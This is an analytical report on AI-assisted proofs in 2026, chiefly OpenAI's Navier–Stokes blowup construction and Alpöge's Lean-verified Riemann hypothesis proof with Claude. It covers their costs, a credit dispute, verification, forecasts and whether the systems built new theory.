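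OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars" on a call with reporters, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) cites an outside estimate that a customer would have paid between several million and about ten million dollars at list prices. The estimate also includes a guess that the computing cost OpenAI about one million dollars.

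These sums leave out the other problems the system tried, which took about 170 billion of the roughly 300 billion tokens it wrote. OpenAI attempted all six open prize problems and announced a solution to one that day. The announcement gives a better record of failures than most, but one in six is not a meaningful success rate because the agents did not spend equal effort on each problem.

### One long chain or many shorter ones?

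A mathematician who spends seven years on a theorem can build each year's work on the year before, but the agents had only 88 hours. However they shared their results, no sequence of thoughts in which each depended on the last could take longer than that. At the average writing speed, the longest such sequence would have about 13 million tokens, or one ten-thousandth of the total, so most of the work must have happened in parallel.

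The individual chains were still long by Olympiad standards. The average agent wrote the equivalent of about 36,000 words between messages, whereas the proofs Alexander Wei described in 2025 ran to ten pages at most. These are averages, and some agents may have sent results constantly while others may have worked alone for hours. On its other problems, the system wrote about 77,000 tokens per message, so the Navier–Stokes agents communicated more often for the amount they wrote. The problem may have needed more coordination, or agents in a larger group may just have had more to tell each other.

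The run gives some support to Richard Ngo's idea that people can divide very long projects into parts that don't require an overview of the whole. Ten thousand agents could test different vortex shapes, pulses and estimates at the same time. But the design of the vortex depended on what the pulses could do, so an agent, or a group through its messages, had to consider both together. The finished proof is also a single long argument, so an error in the construction of the vortex could invalidate everything that OpenAI's paper builds on it.

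OpenAI mentions Lean only as a check at the end. It does not explain how the agents avoided building on false lemmas during the search, the problem Yann LeCun raises in his argument about accumulating errors. The agents may have checked one another's work, used Lean along the way, or made so many attempts that one was sound. Each explanation would lead to a different forecast for longer projects.

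A direct test would give the same model the same problem with fewer agents or fewer messages. The Euler run offers a hint, because it also answered a well-known open question and used about 5,000 agent-hours, or two and a half working years. If its result is right, solving such a problem does not always take thousands of agents.

### The work that came before

Mathematicians had looked for blowups in fluids for many years, often starting with the Euler equations because they leave out viscosity. Thomas Hou, of the California Institute of Technology, led one of the best-known efforts. In 2013 he and Guo Luo simulated a fluid in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves rotate in opposite directions. The rotation of the fluid near the wall seemed to become infinitely fast. In 2022 Hou and Jiajie Chen posted a 177-page proof that this kind of blowup happens, using a computer to verify many of the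 estimates.

That programme took about a decade and gave mathematicians good reason to think that smooth flows could break down. But the Clay problem has no wall like the cylinder's, and viscosity could prevent a blowup that happens without it. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, list Chen and Hou's work as related research, but OpenAI's historical survey doesn't mention it. Hou's programme therefore looks more like encouragement for the field than a source of the method.

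Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed a different programme that uses an outside force. As Tao (2026) explains, they start with a flow and add a small, rapidly varying wave to a small part of it. The existing flow amplifies the wave exponentially until the wave dominates. They then add a finer wave and repeat the process. Their earlier results did not answer versions C and D because they needed a rough force.

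Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge spent about a year extending this programme with help from Claude and Codex. Progress was slow for most of that time. In mid-August 2026 they obtained blowups with a smooth force for the Euler equations and the related Boussinesq equations. They checked the proofs in Lean and posted them on 7 September, the day before OpenAI's announcement. Gusev and Bernal Neira report that the pair also had a result for a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity, but withheld it because they had not finished verifying it.

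Their project used AI for long work in a different way. Two mathematicians who knew the literature chose a promising programme and worked on it for a year, using AI models to help extend the arguments. Buckmaster thinks a mathematician and a language model can now do all of this in a month. OpenAI's system took a few days but used far more computing power, and it started after rumours of the pair's progress had spread.

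### The dispute over credit

Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and then used their method to solve the full problem. Buckmaster also questioned whether the company had drawn on drafts that he and Alpöge had kept in Codex, but he did not claim to know that it had.

OpenAI denies using Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. It acknowledges that a rumour prompted its effort, and says it later realised the rumour was about them. But it says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. After checking its proof in Lean on 6 September, OpenAI contacted the pair to propose releasing the results together. It recognises their priority on the Euler equations with a force.

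OpenAI said in its announcement that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Hindustan Times reports a stronger denial, in which OpenAI says its own investigation found that nothing Buckmaster typed into Codex had affected the system, even through training.

The proofs provide only limited evidence. Howlett describes OpenAI's Navier–Stokes method as similar to the pair's, and both involve a smooth force and waves that the surrounding flow amplifies. But OpenAI says the proofs differ significantly, and Lei and Ren describe a clear difference in what the waves do. Alpöge and Buckmaster build their blowups by amplifying finer and finer layers of waves, whereas in OpenAI's construction a vortex blows up and the waves correct the momentum around it.

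OpenAI's use of a force does not by itself suggest copying, since versions C and D of the official problem allow one. Comparing the papers also cannot show what data the model was trained on. Outsiders therefore cannot settle the question from the published proofs, and Gusev and Bernal Neira decline to judge it.

The rumour still matters when we ask what the AI system achieved by itself. Choosing a problem at the right moment is part of research, and OpenAI's researchers made that choice in response to news about other mathematicians. Believing that somebody else had just solved a prize problem gave OpenAI a reason to spend millions of dollars on the remaining ones. The rumour overstated what the pair had done, but their work still affected when OpenAI started.

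### What experts had checked by late November

On 11 September, the Clay Mathematics Institute said the problem had "apparently been settled" and called its review "deliberately unhurried". Its rules require that a solution be in print for at least two years and be generally accepted by mathematicians. OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize.

Independent reviewers had not finished reading the 166-page paper when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote their account in late September. Their reading was more important because the paper and its Lean code didn't match in places.

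Lei and Ren, specialists at Fudan University, have since rewritten the proof in two parts. They call OpenAI's work a major advance and claim no original mathematical contribution. They explain the inner core of the vortex with a new, simpler model and reconstruct the pressure only once in each round of corrections, whereas OpenAI's proof also reconstructs it at intermediate steps. These simplifications are good evidence that Lei and Ren understand the argument in detail. Their papers run to more than 280 pages, considerably longer than the original, and other specialists still have to check them.

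Researchers have also begun to study how much the blowup depends on the force. In *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026), Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol prove that flows that become nearly symmetric about an axis cannot blow up in this way if the force is *analytic*. An analytic force is smoother than the prize problem requires, and its values in any small region determine it everywhere. A force of zero is analytic, so removing the force from OpenAI's construction probably would not answer the unforced question.

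On 20 November, Buckmaster and Alpöge claimed to have answered that question another way. Their 79-page paper describes a blowup with no outside force. If correct, it settles the form of the problem that most people mean by "Navier–Stokes" and shows that smooth flows can break down by themselves. But a key step relies on numerical data that they did not release with the paper. They said the data would follow, but until then nobody else could fully check the result, Hindustan Times reported shortly after the announcement.

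## The Riemann hypothesis: weeks of guided work and 17 million lines

Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, the same day he and Tristan Buckmaster posted their Navier–Stokes paper. He had worked on the proof with Anthropic's Claude for six weeks, according to a BBC report cited in Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. That is about eleven times as long as OpenAI's 88-hour run on Navier–Stokes. A specialist in number theory directed much of the work on the proof.

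### The hypothesis and its generalised form

The zeta function begins as a sum over the whole numbers:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians can also write the zeta function as a product with one factor for each prime, which is why it contains information about the primes. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the function for complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, for well-understood reasons. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the other zeros have real part 1/2.

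The zeros determine how much the number of primes up to x differs from the usual estimate. Below one trillion, there are about 37.6 billion primes, and the estimate is off by only 38,262, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026). If the hypothesis is true, the error never grows much faster than √x, which is one million when x is one trillion.

The generalised Riemann hypothesis is the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions, which mathematicians use to study the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. Some also use the name for claims about much wider families of functions.

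### Before the six weeks

After Alpöge graduated from Harvard in 2014, he told CNN Türk that proving the hypothesis was his dream, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* notes that Jacob Tsimerman supervised his undergraduate thesis. The six weeks therefore exclude most of Alpöge's preparation, just as the time Tsimerman spent on the André–Oort conjecture excludes his months of reading.

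Claude had also attempted the problem in August, when an unreleased version tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 subordinate agents check its work. According to Scientific American, staff did little more than tell it to "keep going". Claude raised the share of zeros known to lie on the line but did not prove the hypothesis. Anthropic reported that Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman then studied the result.

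James Maynard, a Fields medallist at Oxford, told Scientific American that there was "no pathway for any of these approaches to deal with the actual Riemann hypothesis". Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would not have proved the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many zeros and some could still lie elsewhere without lowering that percentage.

### From a simpler case to the proof

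Alpöge described the work in a four-page note on his website, with a timeline that he says Claude compiled. According to thezvi, the first entry is the "Stepanov determinant", which OpenAI announced on 6 October, the day it released its hundreds of results. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Claude were trying several approaches to the distribution of primes on 20 October, made the breakthrough on 15 November by combining methods, and reached the generalised hypothesis the next day.

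According to Torres's summary, Quanta Magazine describes the collaboration as months of repeated, expert-guided work, while the timeline covers only 41 days. The two are compatible because Alpöge writes that he and Claude had worked together on a broad range of mathematics "in recent months". He also had other work during the 41 days, including the Navier–Stokes paper, so we don't know how many hours he spent on Riemann.

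His starting point was a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov, which proves a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The central step limits how many points a curve can have. Suppose there are N points. Stepanov constructs a polynomial of degree d that is zero at each of them with *multiplicity* m, which means roughly that it is zero m times over at the same place. A nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros counted this way, so

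N × m ≤ d

and N can be no larger than d/m. A high multiplicity therefore gives a strong limit.

Checking multiplicity normally involves differentiating the polynomial, and there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge writes that he thought of combining two very different ideas that both appeared in a simpler "toy setting". He then guided the work to a similar situation for the real problem, which led him and Claude to consider chains of *theta lifts*. A theta lift turns one highly symmetric function into another with a different kind of symmetry, and each lift would imitate one unit of multiplicity.

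In Alpöge's account, Claude's most striking suggestion was the length of the chain. For a weighted count of the primes up to X, it proposed √X lifts, or about a million when X is a trillion. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) also credits Claude with the idea of the chain itself, but Alpöge writes that the simpler setting "led us" to it, so the credit for that step is less clear.

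Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", and that the √X suggestion was one of tens of surprises. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports a footnote in which he says he is not an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them, based on a machine-written summary, "might make zero sense".

This account comes from one participant, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He published it the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, and he rejects the cynical interpretation of the timing. A detailed record of the sessions would show how many suggestions he rejected and how often he had to redirect the model, which readers can't determine from the proof itself.

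### Guided work and single prompts

Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, according to the Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. In that kind of test, a person chooses a question and the model returns an answer. Alpöge instead steered the model through several stages, each of which depended on the results of the one before. For example, nobody could ask how many theta lifts the argument needed until work in the simpler setting had suggested using them.

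The two ways of working were also connected, because the Riemann project's timeline starts with one of OpenAI's October results. A model can contribute to a long project by producing a useful result in a short one, if somebody recognises what the result is good for.

The August attempt is a better comparison, since Anthropic's models worked on the same problem both times. Claude had almost no guidance in August and improved a partial result. Three months later, it helped prove the whole hypothesis with an expert, Alpöge, choosing the approach. This suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered, but the second project also lasted weeks, OpenAI's October work was available by then, and the model may have been stronger.

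### How long is the proof?

Alpöge published the proof only as Lean code, in 14 archives. The code has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, and Maier reports that it contains around 819,000 theorems and lemmas. A person reading one line per second without a break would need 201 days to read it all, so Alpöge could not have read everything Claude wrote while guiding the work.

Alpöge also wrote that a version in ordinary language had reached more than 250,000 pages. Many newspapers repeated the figure, but on 23 November he said it was a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He admitted that the code contained a lot of unnecessary material.

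Volunteers tried to remove that material in a project called rh-trim. They found that the final argument takes up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, including much established mathematics not yet in Mathlib, Lean's main library of formal mathematics. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports that deleting everything the main theorems never use would shorten the proof by only about 8%, and that the volunteers could not get the trimmed version to compile.

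On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released two much shorter versions in a public repository called grh-lean. One is meant to be readable and the other uses as little code as possible.

| Version | Code only | With comments and blank lines | Files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | about 15 million lines | 17.4 million lines | 175,187 |
| Readable | about 300,000 | 477,000 | 801 |
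| Compact | about 76,000 | 113,000 | 792 |

Some headlines gave a reduction of more than 99.5% by comparing the original's total length with the compact version's code alone. When both are counted the same way, the compact version is about 154 times shorter with comments and blank lines and about 200 times shorter without them. An ordinary computer with 12 processor cores can build the compact version in one or two hours, while the original took 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine.

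Claude wrote all the code and explanations for the new versions, while Sernau and his colleagues gave direction and advice. Sernau says he replaced each definition with its full contents, which turned the proof into one long, flat argument. This let him find simplifications that spanned many files, and he then packed the result back into definitions. Some parts needed entirely new arguments, one of which let the team drop everything related to Vandiver's conjecture, an old question about number systems built from roots of 1.

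The compact version is therefore partly a different proof of the same theorems. It shows that proving the hypothesis does not take 17 million lines, but we can't tell from it how long the search was or how much of the longer route Claude had to explore before finding a proof. Shortening a finished proof is also easier than finding one, because Lean can check at every stage that the proof is still valid.

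A length of 76,000 lines is not extraordinary for formal mathematics. It is about three times that of the 25,000-line formalisation of the strong prime number theorem that Math Inc. announced in 2025. An even shorter proof may be possible. ITHome quoted a commenter who claimed to have rewritten about 70% of the proof in 35,000 lines, using one agent and a $100 OpenAI subscription. If that is right and the rest could be written as densely, the whole proof would take about 50,000 lines.

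Nobody can reliably convert these line counts into pages. ITHome estimates that the compact version would fill fewer than 1,300 pages, but bases this on the 250,000-page joke. Axiom Math's translation of the Stacks Project used about 2,090 lines per page, and at that rate the compact proof would fill only 36 pages. The most useful evidence is the length of the written explanations. By 1 December there were two detailed ones, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. AI did much of the writing, so both may be longer than necessary, but they suggest an argument about as long as the geometric Langlands proof, at least until mathematicians simplify it.

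### What the Lean and Mathlib communities certified

On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities said in a published joint statement that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The organisations that support Lean and Mathlib's development endorsed the joint statement.

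The proof uses a formal version of the hypothesis that was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll had described it more than a year earlier in a peer-reviewed article, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Neither Alpöge nor Claude could therefore have worded the statement to make it easier to prove. Two programs confirmed that the theorem in the archive matched Mathlib's version and that nobody had changed the definitions.

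Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology kept a public record of the checks. Every file compiled, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Four checkers written independently of Lean's kernel accepted the proof. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof. The checkers worked on an exported copy, so code hidden in the original files could not run during these checks.

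Volunteers also combined the new proof with an existing formalisation to obtain Robin's inequality, Maier reports. This classical statement concerns σ(n), the sum of the numbers that divide n:

σ(n) < e^γ n ln ln n for every n above 5,040

Here γ is a constant of about 0.577. Mathematicians have long known that the inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Deriving the inequality is another check that the formal statement of the hypothesis is correct, because a wrongly worded statement would probably not lead to it.

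Some checks were unfinished when the communities issued their statement. On the morning of 22 November, Lean's default kernel and its stricter "paranoid" version were still processing the full export. The shorter proof later made checking much easier, and Sernau's team successfully ran the official comparison tool and several independent checkers on it. Techno-Science reported that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo announced on 26 November that he had found no errors in his own check of the shorter proof.

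The quoted certificate names only the Riemann hypothesis. Sutherland's record covers five theorems, four of which state the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. Neither covers wider families of functions, such as the one in the *extended* Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge expected to prove "with more time".

Axiom Math announced progress in that direction on 29 November, claiming a proof based on Alpöge's method for the Dedekind zeta functions of two large classes of number systems. An independent check the next day confirmed that the code compiled, but the code assumes three outside results as axioms. Root.cz notes that somebody still has to check that these axioms match the published theorems they stand for.

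### What mathematicians understand so far

Few experts doubt that the hypothesis has been proved. Sutherland told Scientific American the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero", Maier reports, and Maynard told The New York Times he was "98 or 99 percent certain". But Maynard thinks nobody fully understands the proof yet, according to a BBC report of 2 December cited in Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

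Understanding of the proof is improving quickly. Rubinstein has outlined the main argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct objects that must be divisible by a very large number but cannot be very large. A nonzero whole number divisible by a million, for example, has to be at least a million in size. Stepanov's argument has a similar tension, because a polynomial must have many zeros but its degree limits how many it can have. In the Riemann proof, the competing constraints of divisibility and size eventually give estimates tied to the exponent 1/2.

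Rubinstein wrote his fuller account with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The 22 November version is 265 pages long and still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. As of 1 December, no independent mathematician had reviewed either of the longer explanations in full, and Sernau said nobody had read all of the shortened code. The reports mention objections to technical points and terminology but no serious error.

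Some mathematicians think Alpöge should have waited. Andrew Granville called the release "garbled" and said a readable account should have come first. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Brian Conrad, who had been reading Alessandro Masullo's separate human attempt, said it was "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof without fully understanding it. These objections concern Alpöge's conduct and the proof's value to other mathematicians, not whether the proof is correct.

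The Clay Mathematics Institute has not decided whether to award its $1 million prize. In early December its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*. As with Navier–Stokes, the two-year wait starts only when a solution is published. A journal article would have to explain the argument to human readers, so the prize process may depend on how quickly people can understand the proof.

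### How far the forecasts missed

Understanding AI reports that superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of 2026. This was the least serious of the missed forecasts, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. One such event is little evidence that the superforecasters were too cautious.

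Other predictions were much further off. Shortly before the announcement, the expected date for a proof on the forecasting site Metaculus was around 2035, and as recently as July it had been in the 2040s. thezvi thinks users actually expected a proof somewhat earlier, because many don't update their forecasts. Daniel Litt, who had listed the obstacles to AI research in 2025, lost an even-odds bet, made in December 2024, that nobody would prove the hypothesis by the end of 2026.

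Terence Tao suggested a date of "maybe 2050" for a proof in mid-October, after the project's timeline had begun. He expected a proof to require a new kind of AI as well as new mathematics, and he was right that humans and AI would produce it together. His date was a guess, given without a probability, but it was 24 years out even though he is a leading mathematician who follows AI closely.

Claude helped with the proof but was no better at predicting it. In a forecast that thezvi reproduces, it gave a 0.05% chance of a proof within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

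Maynard's August remark has held up better than the predicted dates. He said that Claude's approaches at the time could not lead to a proof, and the November proof used a different approach. Experts may be able to tell that a method will fail without being able to predict when someone will find another.

### Which views the proof weakens

The result is hard to reconcile with Yann LeCun's claim that compounding errors make long work by language models hopeless. Without checks, a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.2 million theorems to have an even chance of getting all 819,000 right. Claude almost certainly makes mistakes far more often than that, but Lean let the project reject them. LeCun's formula still applies where there is no reliable way to reject mistakes.

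Tao's experience in March, when AI suggestions for the missing part of a proof wasted more time than they saved, also looks out of date, at least for the strongest unreleased models. If Alpöge's account is accurate, Claude's suggestion to use √X lifts was essential, and an expert had not expected it. But the way the proof came about fits Tao's broader view that people and AI would do better together than AI would alone.

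The proof is also consistent with the view that AI succeeds through breadth of knowledge. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist quoted by Quanta Magazine, said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Alpöge had not mastered large parts of it.

The project does not refute Dwarkesh Patel's argument about learning on the job. Alpöge was there throughout and could remember why earlier attempts had failed, and Lean files could store every lemma that Claude had proved. Six weeks of progress therefore does not require a model that learns as a human colleague would.

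For Alexander Wei and Richard Ngo, the proof is encouraging but hard to measure in human working time. Masullo worked on his own route for almost 12 years and had not finished. We don't know how long a team with Alpöge's starting point would have needed without AI, or how many other famous problems Claude attempted without success. A time horizon for the model alone would also have to exclude whatever Alpöge contributed by choosing the right analogy.

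## Did the systems build theory or draw on it?

An AI system that can assemble a long proof from published mathematics may still be unable to create the concepts a new field needs. The most famous research programmes have usually required both abilities. The AI proofs of 2026 are strong evidence that AI can help assemble long proofs, but much weaker evidence that it can create new concepts.

### What counts as theory-building

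*Theory-building* means creating definitions, structures and general results that others reuse, rather than settling one stated question. About 25 years ago, in "The Two Cultures of Mathematics", Timothy Gowers described a range of attitudes to the two kinds of work. According to his summary in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), the range runs from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value conceptual understanding because it helps them do so, to those who mainly want understanding, and value problems because solving them leads to it.

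In "On Proof and Progress in Mathematics", William Thurston, another Fields medallist, asked how mathematicians advance human understanding. He began by rejecting the obvious question of how they prove theorems, as Collas (2026) points out in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*.

These essays suggest three tests for a proof: whether it introduces new definitions or structures, whether other people can use them on other problems, and whether the work raises new questions. The framework that Jacob Tsimerman and two colleagues built in Hodge theory is a good human example because it later led to further results. Peter Scholze described the same kind of reuse when he said he was mining the geometric Langlands proof for parts.

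Many good papers by human mathematicians would do badly on these tests. Terence Tao estimates that a typical paper in a top journal relies mostly on existing methods, and Andrew Wiles relied on theories that others had developed. Heavy use of known mathematics therefore does not distinguish AI systems from human researchers.

Reuse can also take a long time to appear. Patel notes that Copernicus's model of the solar system, with its circular orbits, made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's older one. Tao told him that Newton explained Kepler's laws of planetary motion about a century after Kepler found them. At the start of December 2026, the AI result on unit distances was about six months old and the Riemann proof less than two weeks old, so a lack of reuse so far would be only weak evidence against an idea.

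### Unit distances and fluids

OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture using number systems whose theory mathematicians had already developed. The arrangements of points were new, and so was the idea of connecting those number systems to the problem.

The result also changes the remaining question, which is now how far above 1 the true exponent in the number of unit distances lies. If the larger number systems also help with other questions about distances, other mathematicians will be able to reuse the link.

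The Navier–Stokes work has a longer human history. According to Scientific American, most experts used to omit the outside force from the equations because they assumed it didn't affect whether a blowup could happen. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa realised that the force might offer a way to cause one.

Tao compares Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach to convex integration, which also adds rapidly varying corrections to a solution. In their approach, however, the added waves have very little effect on the slower flow that amplifies them. With AI help, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster extended the approach to the Boussinesq equations, the Euler equations and the equations for fluid moving through a porous material. Tao (2026) discusses all three together in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. The approach has therefore proved reusable,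 but people had the founding idea.

OpenAI's proof is harder to classify. Scientific American credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with developing the approach that the AI used, so the general strategy of using a force was already known. But Lei and Ren found that the waves in OpenAI's construction serve a different purpose, which means the combination of vortex and pulses may be a new structure.

Lei and Ren's simpler version of the proof is a good sign that others can reuse parts of the construction. Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol have also taken up the new question of which forces allow such a blowup. But human specialists had to do much of the explaining. OpenAI's paper contains little of the explanation that usually comes with a new discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

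### New ideas in the Riemann proof

The Riemann proof appears to rely heavily on existing theory. Number theorist Filippo Nuccio remarked that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Torres reports that Tao's first impression was similar, as he saw much of the Langlands programme and arithmetic geometry in it. In a statement that thezvi reproduces, Alpöge himself wrote that the argument contains "an astounding amount of mathematics".

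The final argument takes up only 6.6% of the code in the original proof, but some of the tools built in the rest may be new, so we can't tell from the code's length how much of the proof is new.

There is also evidence of new ideas. Alpöge says he combined two very different ideas from a simpler setting. He calls one of them "new and shocking" because it gives a very simple proof of a related result that mathematicians had been especially proud of. If specialists confirm this, the idea is already useful outside the problem that made it famous. The long chain of theta lifts that replaces multiplicity also appears to be new, although theta lifts themselves already existed.

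These claims come from a participant who does not fully understand the proof. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledged a limited mastery of higher-rank automorphic forms, which are among the highly symmetric functions that theta lifts transform. The number theorists Hector Pasten and Carlo Pagano discussed with Scientific American what the new ideas could lead to if the proof held. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof but did not explain its ideas.

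Understanding AI quotes Tao as saying in March 2026 that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or "a new connection between two previously unconnected areas". The Algorithmic Bridge quotes only the part about new mathematics and suggests that Claude did not invent an entirely new kind. That may be true, but it would not contradict Tao's expectation. The proof connects an argument about curves over finite number systems with chains of theta lifts, which fits the second possibility reasonably well. Specialists still have to judge how new the connection is.

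Within nine days, Axiom Math made the first attempt to reuse the method, announcing a partial extension to Dedekind zeta functions. This is much better evidence of theory-building than the many theorems that mathematicians had proved assuming the generalised hypothesis. Those theorems depend only on the hypothesis being true, so any correct proof of it would establish them equally well.

People chose all three questions, so none of these results tests whether an AI system can find a question worth years of work.

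### What wide reading gives a model

Knowledge of the literature across many fields helps explain how a system could make such connections without building much theory itself. Suppose mathematics had 60 fields. A mathematician who knew four of them well could look for connections in six pairs of fields, while a language model with expert knowledge of all 60 could look in 1,770. For proofs that combine three fields, the mathematician would have four possible combinations and the model would have 34,220.

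Most of these combinations would lead nowhere, and the model would still have to recognise a useful one. But a connection can go unnoticed for decades just because few people know both sides of it. Anthropic similarly described Claude's partial result on the zeta function in August as a sign that AI can extend the reach of mathematicians' ideas.

Attempts to solve a famous problem also produce a large body of work. *The Riemann Hypothesis* (Connes, 2026) appeared nine months before the proof and surveyed 165 years of approaches to the problem. The people who built that theory did not solve the problem, but a model can use their theory without repeating the years of work.

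How much time a system saves by already knowing the relevant mathematics depends on how much of a research programme is spent learning it. In a seven-year project, the system would still have six years of work to do if the learning takes one year, but only one if it takes six. Nobody has measured this share for a representative set of projects.

Tsimerman spent eight months on Peter Sarnak's reading list, only about 4% of the 15 years between his arrival at Princeton and the full proof of the André–Oort conjecture. That is a minimum for the share of time he spent learning, because he kept learning during those years. A mathematician who wanted to master everything in the Riemann proof would probably need to spend a much larger share of the project reading. That may be one reason six weeks of guided work were enough. But we can't infer from those six weeks how long a system would have needed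 to develop the same number theory from scratch.

Some of what Tsimerman learned came from failed attempts, which mathematicians rarely publish. A model trained on finished proofs gets the methods that worked but much less of the experience that taught people when to use them. An expert such as Alpöge can supply some of that experience by choosing a promising approach.

Models should therefore do worse in fields where little has been written down. The mistakes Emily Riehl found at the edge of her field in 2025 fit this prediction, but models have improved a lot since.

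First Proof gives mixed evidence. The successful systems adapted a published argument for the problem about Möbius bands, while ProofCouncil found its own approach to the problem about random processes. Systems can also produce some of their own material when little has been published. AlphaProof, for example, trained on variations of a hard problem before returning to the original. But Lean could check AlphaProof's proof attempts immediately, and there is no similar check for whether a new definition will be useful.

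Unit distance, Navier–Stokes and Riemann all belong to areas that mathematicians have studied for decades, so they don't test Steven Byrnes's prediction that language models cannot build a field from concepts missing from their training data. Researchers could test it directly by training a model only on mathematics from before a certain year, giving it problems that later led to new theory, and comparing its definitions with the ones people developed. They would have to remove later ideas very thoroughly, and the model would have less text to learn from, so a failure could have several causes.

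### A proof that nobody understands

Some mathematicians object that a correct proof is not progress if nobody understands it. On 3 September 2026, five days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao used the Navier–Stokes problem to explain how an AI solution could harm a field. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) summarises his scenario, in which a company runs the whole search internally with enormous computing power and keeps the process private. The company technically solves the problem but adds almost nothing to mathematics. Tao worried that this "contaminates the problem as a source of further advances".

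An open problem gives people a reason to develop new methods, and they may lose that reason once they know the answer. Only part of the scenario Tao feared has happened with Navier–Stokes. OpenAI ran the search internally on an unreleased model, but it published a paper and Lean code, and specialists have used both to continue the work. Yang–Mills is closer to that scenario, because as of early November OpenAI had shown the written proof only to a committee.

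On 11 September, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists published a declaration called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". The signatories range from Pierre Deligne, who won the medal in 1978, to Yu Deng, who won it in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed.

The medallists object to companies using open problems as benchmarks for their models. In the passages Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* quotes, they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. They write that companies often announce solutions in a rush, with no time to isolate the new methods or cite earlier work properly. They warn that ideas conceived by AI would "never become fully alive" unless mathematicians developed them and passed them on.

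According to the full text, which Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI* gives in Romanian, the solution of a famous problem was always a clear sign that somebody had found interesting new methods, which other mathematicians then studied and simplified. People had to develop those methods to reach the answer. If an AI system can reach it by combining existing methods, a solved problem is much weaker evidence of new theory. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared this to dropping someone on the summit of Everest from the air, which is very different from climbing it.

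Gowers did not sign, but he agrees that people learn a lot from working on problems they fail to solve. At about the age of 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, starting with cubes. He wrote down the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those, and saw a pattern:

1, 8, 27, 64, 125 → 7, 19, 37, 61 → 12, 18, 24 → 6, 6

He found that taking differences of the sequence of nth powers repeatedly eventually gives a constant sequence of n!. This did not prove the theorem, but discovering difference sequences himself helped him understand polynomials better when he later studied them, and a finished proof from an AI system cannot replace that experience.

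The Riemann proof greatly widened the gap between certainty and understanding. For most of history, people could check a proof only by following its reasoning, so the same text convinced them and explained the result. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that Lean separates convincing from explaining. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University objected that mathematics is really about the question "why?", and that Alpöge's proof "doesn't answer it at all".

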